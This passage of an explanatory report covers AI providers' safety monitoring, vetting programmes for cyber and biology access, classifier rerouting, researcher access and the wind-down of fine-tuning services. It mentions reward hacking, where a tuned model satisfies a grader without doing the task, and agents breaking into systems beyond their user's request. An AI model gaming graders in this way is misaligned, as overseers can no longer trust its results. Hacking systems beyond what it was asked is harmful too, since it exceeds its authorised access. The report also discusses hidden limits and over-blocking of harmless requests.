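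Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describe a data flow with four main steps:

1. Claude answers the request, and the usual classifiers check it.
2. The prompt and reply go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
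3. Automated systems read a rolling window of these records. They look for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of a stolen key, or an agent breaking into systems its user never asked it to touch.
4. If they find one, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security staff collect it and investigate with their own logs.

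On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data stays in that company's cloud. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the records. A business that processes a billion tokens a day produces about 4 gigabytes of text daily, or about 120 gigabytes a month. Storing a month's text should cost a few dollars a month, at two or three cents a gigabyte. The staff who investigate the alerts will cost far more.

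OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar flow, except that while the customer gets the full alert, OpenAI also gets its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read the text behind the alert, but a customer who appeals can choose to show them the relevant conversations. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review even under zero data retention because the law requires it to report them.

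| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and replies | Who gets an alert about a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | The provider, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI in outline |

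Who gets the alert matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model. A bank wants to know if its key has been stolen or one of its agents is misbehaving, but an alert is useless if it goes to a company that is using Claude to attack others. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention receiving any part of them. That is a reasonable risk with a large regulated bank and would be a bad one with an unknown start-up. The real-time classifiers still apply to everyone, but the stored records were supposed to catch what those miss. OpenAI kept more ability to intervene, though this means it may suspend a customer over text that nobody at OpenAI has read.

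Both systems also require customers to trust the provider's account of what the checking software does and what it sends back, since the software has to read the text to check it. "Zero retention" is a slightly odd name when a month of prompts may sit in storage, even if the customer owns that storage, and a court could order the customer to produce them. Willing advises buyers to ask whether zero retention also covers metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

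OpenAI also limits its promise by reserving the right, in its documentation, to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers after written notice. It may then keep those customers' text in encrypted logs that its staff can read only if the law requires it. Alternatively, it may keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This seems sensible, but a customer with zero retention today can't be sure of having it for the next model.

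### The rollout so far

Anthropic's system reached its first customers in late November 2026 (Europa Press, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos*, 2026). It is in public beta for eligible organisations on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud. It is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry, although Anthropic runs the models there itself. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. Neither company gave a detection rate when it announced its system, so outsiders can't yet tell whether moving the logs has reduced safety.

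Anthropic had meanwhile let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications until the new system was ready. So for nearly three months, it sold its strongest generally available model to some customers without keeping the records it had introduced in June for safety reasons. It may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk. It also gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

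Bargaining power probably mattered too. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design the system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Subscribers without an enterprise account had no comparable say, and the June rule still applies to them.

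## Who may use which capabilities, and on what terms?

Providers set some limits for every customer by contract and lift others for customers they have vetted. For example, if a bank asks Claude Fable 5.2 to attack the bank's own login page as a test, Anthropic's safeguards will probably send the request to a weaker model unless the bank has passed a separate check.

### What every customer agrees to

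Before sending a first request, a customer accepts the provider's terms and its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, such as the nine categories OpenAI published in 2021. The policy also covers the customer's end users. If a visitor gets a shop's chatbot to write phishing emails, the shop can lose its account even though it didn't intend this use.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. OpenAI made an exception for models that only classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. Anthropic's clause was the broadest and covered competing products and services as well as models. Read literally, it could apply to many customers, since Anthropic also sells a coding tool and a security scanner.

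The companies differed more on how customers had to protect their end users. If a product gave the public legal, medical or financial advice, Anthropic required a qualified professional to review the output and the customer to disclose the use of AI. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Google didn't allow customers to use the Gemini API in apps aimed at people under 18, while Anthropic allowed such apps with extra safeguards.

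None of the three had mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea on its list of supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its rule to ownership, so a company in Singapore can't use Claude if Chinese companies own more than half of it. Rules about location are hard to enforce. The Russian and Iranian influence operators that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had connected through VPNs.

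Identity checks are harder to get around. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic requires a government ID and a live selfie for some features, and can ban accounts that fail the check or connect from unsupported places. In 2025 OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API.

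### One model with two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model at the same price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that their safeguards differ. Anyone with a suitable account can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to customers it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older model usually answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests, and Claude Opus 5 handles biology requests. This happens automatically in most of Anthropic's own applications, but API customers have to configure it. If they don't, their software has to handle the refusal.

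Anthropic has moved the boundary over time. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from the model's launch around the start of September 2026, says that customers could now use Fable to find weaknesses in software but not to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic still redirected penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses. It also redirected searches for weaknesses in compiled programs, presumably because a defender usually has the source code and an attacker often doesn't.

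For most work, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was wider for the previous pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards can therefore also reduce the model's performance for programmers whose work has nothing to do with security.

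### Getting approved for security work

Security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026 it had a single level of access and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a weakness is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
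| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can get Defense Access by showing a passport or another photo ID and describing their work. They may also need to provide a selfie. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one of several proofs in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or credit in the public CVE register for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for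 Specialized Access.

Applicants for all tiers must also confirm that they protect their accounts, for instance by replacing API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. This is sensible, because anyone who steals a vetted customer's key also gets the relaxed safeguards.

Approval covers only the organisation's own code and systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval for each service, and may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product built on Claude if its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own prompts aren't eligible yet.

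Some uses are prohibited for everyone, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. In an email approving one customer, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of the customer's status. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards either. Researchers who need those loosened apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invite-only when Mythos 5.1 came out, according to IntuitionLabs' *claude fable 5.1 · claude mythos 5.1*.

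Access can depend as much on where a customer is based and how it buys Claude as on what the customer does. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic worked with the US government on expanding access. On Amazon Bedrock, the Cyber Verification Program is so far open only to organisations with an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags.

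### What OpenAI sells to vetted customers

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security customers, called Daybreak, but charges more for its specialised model. Its September 2026 price list had two Daybreak names, "blue" and "red", presumably after the security profession's terms for defenders and attackers. Blue pointed to the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 for input and $20 for output, and red to GPT-5.6 Cyber, at $12.50 and $75. A request the size of the handbook example would have cost about 16 cents with blue and 55 cents with red.

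The premium for GPT-6 Cyber has shrunk, and it now costs only twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google charge no premium for their versions. A higher price might pay for vetting and monitoring, or it might reflect what security firms are willing to pay. It does little to keep out attackers, since 55 cents is trivial to anyone planning to extort millions.

OpenAI offers life-sciences customers two routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models, while GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for frontier research that OpenAI limits to approved internal use. OpenAI's September price list set rates of $5 and $25 for Rosalind's research version from 5 October. That was half the price of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI doesn't always charge more for a restricted model.

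Only organisations can apply through the biology form. An applicant must show that the research fits its institution's mission, and may then use the access only for the work it described in the application. It must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who watches for that misuse. If it suspects that someone has misused the access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that arise from use that breaks the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, at its sole discretion.

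These demands are reasonable for a drug company with a compliance department, but a small university laboratory may have equally good reasons to study a virus and no one responsible for preventing insider threats. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects, and offers special access to select institutions that already have service agreements.

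### Requests blocked by mistake

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, including ones it knew were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. Its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and useful research can look much like harmful research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom. A classifier precise enough to tell useful research from harmful research would have taken weeks or months longer to build, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one.

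Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August, Anthropic reported that biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could ask Fable to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work.

The 85% is an average over all of Anthropic's products, where everyday health questions are presumably far more common than questions about protein design. Professional biologists gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month it offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits for a project, but said that those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to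 Opus-class models for now.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that drop came from the decision to permit searches for software weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurately the classifier applies the same rules. These figures also don't measure how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally flags dangerous material, but its announcement gave no rate.

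Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards would redirect requests in under 5% of sessions overall, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. For a company with 10,000 sessions a day, that could still mean several hundred redirected sessions a day. They would also be unevenly spread, so a hospital or a security firm might see them all day while an accounting firm might never notice one.

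Fable 5 also launched with limits on requests to help develop frontier language models, and Anthropic didn't tell users when it applied them. This was worse than an open refusal, because a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it agreed to make them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

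The ways to appeal are fairly limited. A verified security customer whose request is wrongly blocked should first check that an administrator has switched the access on, because on most products it doesn't start automatically. The customer can then describe the request in a form, which Anthropic promises its staff will review. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and can keep using the generally available models in the meantime. In both cases, Anthropic reviews its own decision. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

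### Researchers who study the models

Verification programmes mostly serve people who want to use a model for their own work. Researchers who want to know whether the model itself is safe need other kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research to see what access it had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They sorted the answers into five kinds:

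- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading replies, ideally with the probability of each token
- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its internals, such as the weights and the intermediate results of a calculation
- modifying those internals
- background information, such as the training data, the model's size and related models to compare it with

Most tests of what a model can do needed only sampling, so an ordinary API account was often enough. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, often required inspecting and changing the model's internals, and an ordinary API allows neither. Some researchers dropped projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Others could show how a model behaved but not why, because they didn't know how the company had trained it.

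Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build "research APIs" for people they had reason to trust. These would show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, disclose more about each model and offer families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. They didn't ask providers to make all of this public, and they wanted strong security because some of the information would be sensitive.

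Ordinary APIs have since stopped offering parts of that list. The large providers keep the sizes of their flagship models secret and have removed some sampling settings, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts keep the record of Claude's thinking after editing earlier parts of a conversation. The restriction is meant to make Claude harder to copy through its outputs, but it also removes a way of testing how the thinking depends on what came before.

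Rerouting also means that a researcher who believes they are testing Fable may get some answers from Opus. In a study of dangerous capabilities, Fable might never answer the most interesting questions. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any important analysis.

Researchers also risk losing their accounts, because testing whether a model will help a criminal requires writing the prompts a criminal would write. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed legal and technical protections for this work. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical protection would keep those researchers' accounts from being suspended. The technical protection seems more useful day to day, because a provider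 can close an account quickly and without going to court.

OpenAI's grant programme gives researchers credits but doesn't exempt them from its usage policies. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individual researchers, which helps people without an institution. But it relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and individuals can't get permission to develop exploits. Neither programme gives outsiders access to a model's internals.

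### Should the provider decide?

The argument for vetting is that a provider can tell little about a user's intentions from a prompt alone. If a penetration tester and a criminal ask for the same exploit, a provider that hasn't vetted them has to help both or refuse both. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a Mythos model through an earlier programme, Project Glasswing. When it expanded the programme, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

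Vetting can screen out most attackers, but it can also turn away legitimate professionals. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 people who ask for exploits is an attacker and the rest are professionals. If 90% of the professionals can produce the evidence for Red Team Access and 2% of the attackers can fake it, about one in 2,200 of the people approved would be an attacker. Those turned away would include five professionals for every attacker.

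The complaint against private vetting is mainly about those five, who are likely to be freelancers, new firms and people in countries where the usual certificates are rare or expensive. Their established competitors get a stronger tool for finding weaknesses, which helps them win the contracts that would have let the newcomers qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models.

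Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. A rival that wants to build a scanner on the same model with relaxed safeguards must ask Anthropic for permission for each product. The rules may be entirely justified on safety grounds, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has used them to hold back a competitor, but a rejected rival would find it hard to tell whether it was refused for safety or commercial reasons.

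Shevlane answered this kind of objection by suggesting that governments could set the rules and leave providers to enforce them. The US government now helps review applications for the most dangerous security work, and it worked with Anthropic to develop the company's life-sciences programme. This leaves fewer decisions to private companies. But Brazilians can't vote in American elections, so it is less reassuring for a Brazilian hospital that may depend on the same models to protect its patients' records.

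Vetting still seems better than the alternatives for exploits and virology, where refusing everyone would stop valuable work and serving everyone could be disastrous. There is much less reason to leave appeals to the provider, because an outside reviewer could look at rejected applications without seeing the model's weights or learning how the classifiers work. Providers could also publish how many applicants they reject, from which countries and for what reasons, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

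## How far can customers adapt a hosted model through fine-tuning?

Customers who want a model to behave differently usually start by changing the prompt, which leaves the model's weights as they are. In fine-tuning, customers supply examples of the work they want done, and the provider trains the model further on them, changing its weights so that it handles similar requests the same way. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning since 2021 but is closing the service. New organisations can no longer use it, and existing customers can't start training jobs from 6 January 2027.

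### From a file of examples to a private model

Suppose an online shop wants a model to sort customers' emails into ten categories of its own. The shop first collects examples, each with an email and the right category. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, ten examples are the minimum and 50 good ones are a sensible start. If 50 make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. The shop should also keep some examples out of the training file so that it can test the tuned model on them.

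The shop then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a job. Before training begins, an automated system screens the examples for unsafe content. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of the same OpenAI models on its Azure cloud and screens the data there itself. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, Microsoft stops the job, tells the customer which types of harm it found and doesn't charge for the attempt.

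Training runs on the provider's machines and usually makes several passes, called epochs, through the file. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after every epoch and keeps the last three. The shop may prefer an earlier copy if the final one has started to memorise the examples and does worse on new emails.

OpenAI then tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm instructions, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. If the model gives more bad answers than any category allows, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. A model that passes gets its own ID, which the shop uses in its API requests in place of an ordinary model's name. No other customer can use the model.

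### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

The email sorter is a case of supervised fine-tuning, in which each example contains the right answer. For every token of that answer, the training software calculates a penalty of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave the token. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 0.1 for a probability of 90%. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends this method for classification, translation, fixed output formats and instructions that a model keeps getting wrong.

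Sometimes it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In preference fine-tuning, each example has a prompt, a good reply and a bad one. The version OpenAI sells is called direct preference optimization, and its penalty for each pair is:

penalty = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the same reply, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is 0.69. With β = 1, the penalty falls to 0.22 if training makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one half as likely. OpenAI suggests this method for adjusting the tone of chat messages and the focus of summaries.

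Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program called a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model reads a question about a company's security policy, replies with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and explains why. The right label earns half the score. A second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1 for the other half, so an answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.75 gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

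Reinforcement fine-tuning suits hard tasks where experts agree on the answer, such as some medical diagnoses. It can't teach a task that the model never gets right, because every answer then gets the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. It also works badly on tasks that a model can pass by guessing, since training rewards lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. Microsoft (2026) warns customers about reward hacking, in which scores rise while the answers get worse because the model has learned to satisfy the grader without doing the task. In one of its examples, the model calls the wrong tool in a form that still passes a pattern check.

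### What it costs, and what the customer never gets

OpenAI charges for supervised training by the token and counts every pass. A thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each, trained for three passes, come to 3 million tokens, which cost $75 on GPT-4.1. The table uses the September 2026 price list from OpenAI, in dollars per million tokens except for the cost of the job:

| Base model | Training | 3-million-token job | Ordinary input / output | Tuned input / output |
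|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $75.00 | $2.00 / $8.00 | $3.00 / $12.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5.00 | $15.00 | $0.40 / $1.60 | $0.80 / $3.20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $1.50 | $4.50 | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.20 / $0.80 |
| GPT-4o | $25.00 | $75.00 | $2.50 / $10.00 | $3.75 / $15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | $3.00 | $9.00 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.30 / $1.20 |

OpenAI charges 1.5 times the ordinary rate to run a tuned GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, and twice the ordinary rate for tuned versions of the smaller models. One likely reason is that a private model has only one customer, so the provider has fewer requests to batch together. OpenAI sells reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and charges $100 per hour of training. Running the tuned model costs about 3.6 times the ordinary rate, or half that if the customer shares its data with OpenAI.

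For most customers, the training fee is small compared with the work of preparing the data. Spending three minutes writing or checking each of the thousand examples would take 50 hours, for a training job that costs $75.

The customer can use the tuned model but never gets its weights, so it can't download the model, run it on its own computers or take it to another company. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised that tuned models "remain entirely under your control", but OpenAI stores, runs and tests them and can switch them off. The customer does own its data, including the training file. Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned model between regions and subscriptions, but only within the same company's Azure account.

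### From GPT-3 to the wind-down

By the spring of 2021, Latitude was using a fine-tuned GPT-3 model in AI Dungeon, when few customers could get one. OpenAI then opened a fine-tuning beta to everyone with API access. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, customers could tune the three smaller GPT-3 models themselves but had to fill in a form for Davinci. Training was free, and customers paid only to run the tuned model. OpenAI asked them to contact it before releasing a tuned model to end users, partly so that it could check for safety problems.

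In December 2021 OpenAI announced fine-tuning to all API customers with a set of success stories. Keeper Tax, which looks for tax deductions in freelancers' bank records, added about 500 new examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%, according to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021). OpenAI also reported that fewer than 100 examples were often enough to help. OpenAI picked these customers to advertise the service, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning failed.

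OpenAI extended fine-tuning to GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. By then it charged for training, and in its own example, three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. It also began to screen training data with its moderation service and GPT-4. Some early testers shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model.

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models. One of them, the job site Indeed, sends people personal recommendations. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, shortened its prompts by 80%, and went from sending under a million messages a month to about 20 million. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) predicted that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models". Two years later, OpenAI added a notice at the top of the same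 page saying that fine-tuning was closing.

OpenAI added GPT-4o to its self-serve fine-tuning platform in August 2024. In May 2025 it opened reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini to organisations that had verified their identity, which let customers tune a reasoning model for the first time. Organisations that shared their datasets paid half price, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. OpenAI never added GPT-5 or its successors to the platform.

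OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July it stopped new jobs for those that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini versions of both will be on 14 January. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the last possible day will therefore be usable for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice of those shutdowns, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models.

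Customers who train one last model will also have to test it without OpenAI's evaluation service, which the company made read-only this autumn and plans to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI tells customers to set up evaluations before they fine-tune, and it points them to a separate tool called Promptfoo.

### Why OpenAI is closing the service

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and because "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the quoted passage.

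The price list supports the part about cost. Take a task with a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply, where 1,600 tokens of the prompt are instructions and examples that never change. Suppose fine-tuning makes those 1,600 tokens unnecessary, which is the same 80% cut that Indeed reported. At September's rates for GPT-4.1, and late 2026 rates for GPT-6 Luna, a thousand requests would cost:

| Setup | Cost of 1,000 requests |
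|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the full prompt | $5.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full prompt, mostly cached | $3.20 |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with the short prompt | $3.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna with the full prompt | $0.30 |

Without caching, the tuned model saves $2.00 per thousand requests, so a $75 training job pays for itself after 37,500 requests. With caching, the ordinary model is cheaper than the tuned one. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for all four models, costs a twelfth as much as the tuned GPT-4.1. Even if it wrote 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for every reply, it would cost only $0.80 per thousand requests. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mainly to save money therefore have little reason to keep doing so.

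That isn't true of every customer. A tuned GPT-4.1 nano would cost about $0.24 for the same thousand requests, slightly less than Luna without caching, and a small model that answers immediately can be faster than one that reasons first. Cost also matters less to people who fine-tuned because prompts didn't work. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters says that a prompt, even with reference material added, isn't enough for a consistent personality. This is plausible, because a personality is hard to describe in instructions but fairly easy to show in a few hundred examples, and a model has many chances to drift from its instructions in a long conversation.

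Other customers were upset about losing what they had paid for. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asks whether the money and computing were wasted. Another guesses that OpenAI is short of chips and may bring fine-tuning back when it has spare capacity. That is only a guess, but OpenAI was deciding how to use chips that could also serve its newer models, and a private model that sits idle most of the day is a poor use of them. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer writes that closing the service may save money but hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI.

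The shop still has its thousand examples and can use them to test a new prompt or to train another company's model. OpenAI encouraged customers to build training files from the output of its larger models, a technique called distillation, but its 2025 ban on using that output to build competing models may limit how customers reuse those files. The ban probably wouldn't cover the email sorter, which only classifies text, but a company that wants to train a general chatbot on GPT-4.1's replies should ask a lawyer first.

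### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google still offer

Microsoft has kept fine-tuning of the older OpenAI models open for longer. In February 2026 davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, wrote for Microsoft that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models. By June, Microsoft had moved its dates back further. The table compares OpenAI's dates with those in the June schedule from Microsoft:

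| Base model | OpenAI: last training | OpenAI: last use | Microsoft: last training | Microsoft: last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |

Microsoft's extra months are only for customers who were already fine-tuning these models on Azure. Everyone else had to start before the base model retired, which for GPT-4.1 was due on 14 October 2026. OpenAI announced the January shutdown that same day, so if Microsoft kept to its schedule, customers who began looking for another provider when the notice arrived were already too late to start on Azure.

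Microsoft also sells reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which OpenAI's own platform never offered to the public. It moved from preview to general availability in May 2026, the month OpenAI began its wind-down, but customers need approval, according to Microsoft (2026). So tuning the newer models is technically possible and some demand remains, but OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning that anyone with a credit card could try.

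Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a more ambitious service, announced in June, that uses reinforcement learning on a company's own data and processes, inside the boundary where the company keeps regulated data. It began as a private preview, with Microsoft's engineers working alongside the customer. Microsoft says that AT&T's tuned model costs a fiftieth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for analysing 5G networks and does better on tests it hadn't trained on. This is a sales claim, but it fits fine-tuning's record of making small models excellent at one thing.

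Microsoft is also marketing "MAI Licensed Weights", at first only to companies it works with closely. Judging by the name, customers would receive a licence to weights that Microsoft has trained. If so, it would be an exception to the rule that the weights stay with the provider, though only for a few large companies.

Sawers reported in May that businesses could also still tune Gemini models on Google's cloud and Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's Nova Forge, introduced in December 2025, lets companies build specialised versions of Amazon's own Nova models. They can start from a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the original training, and mix in their own data from there. A customer cannot move a model it tuned at OpenAI to any of these services, so it has to train a new one from its examples and test it again.

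### Prompts, retrieval and open-weight models

Most former fine-tuning customers will probably go back to prompts. When GPT-3 was new, a prompt and its reply had to fit in about 2,000 tokens, which left room for only a few examples. A thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each would nearly fill GPT-6 Astra's context window, and a well-chosen 50 would take up about a twentieth of it. Customers can also change a prompt in minutes, whereas a new training job requires more data, more waiting and another safety test.

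Retrieval is a better choice than fine-tuning when the model lacks information. The customer's software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A shop should use it for prices and stock, because those change daily and a fine-tuned model would keep repeating last month's. Retrieval is also easier to check, since a person can read the passages the model received. However, it does little for style, and it fails if the search returns the wrong document.

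In a LinkedIn post that Sawers quotes, Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software, says that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while almost everyone else works on the software around the model. Both men sell to the second group, but Voss's description seems right.

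Open-weight models are the most durable option for customers who do need to change the weights. Few customers retrain every weight. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, to adjust a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. This requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. A related method, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

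A customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the result indefinitely and move it between hosts. The customer also takes on the provider's work, such as running the servers and keeping them busy enough to justify their cost. Companies that don't want this work can pay someone else to host the model. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B on its platform. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the gap matters little for simple tasks such as sorting emails.

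### What fine-tuning does to a model's refusals

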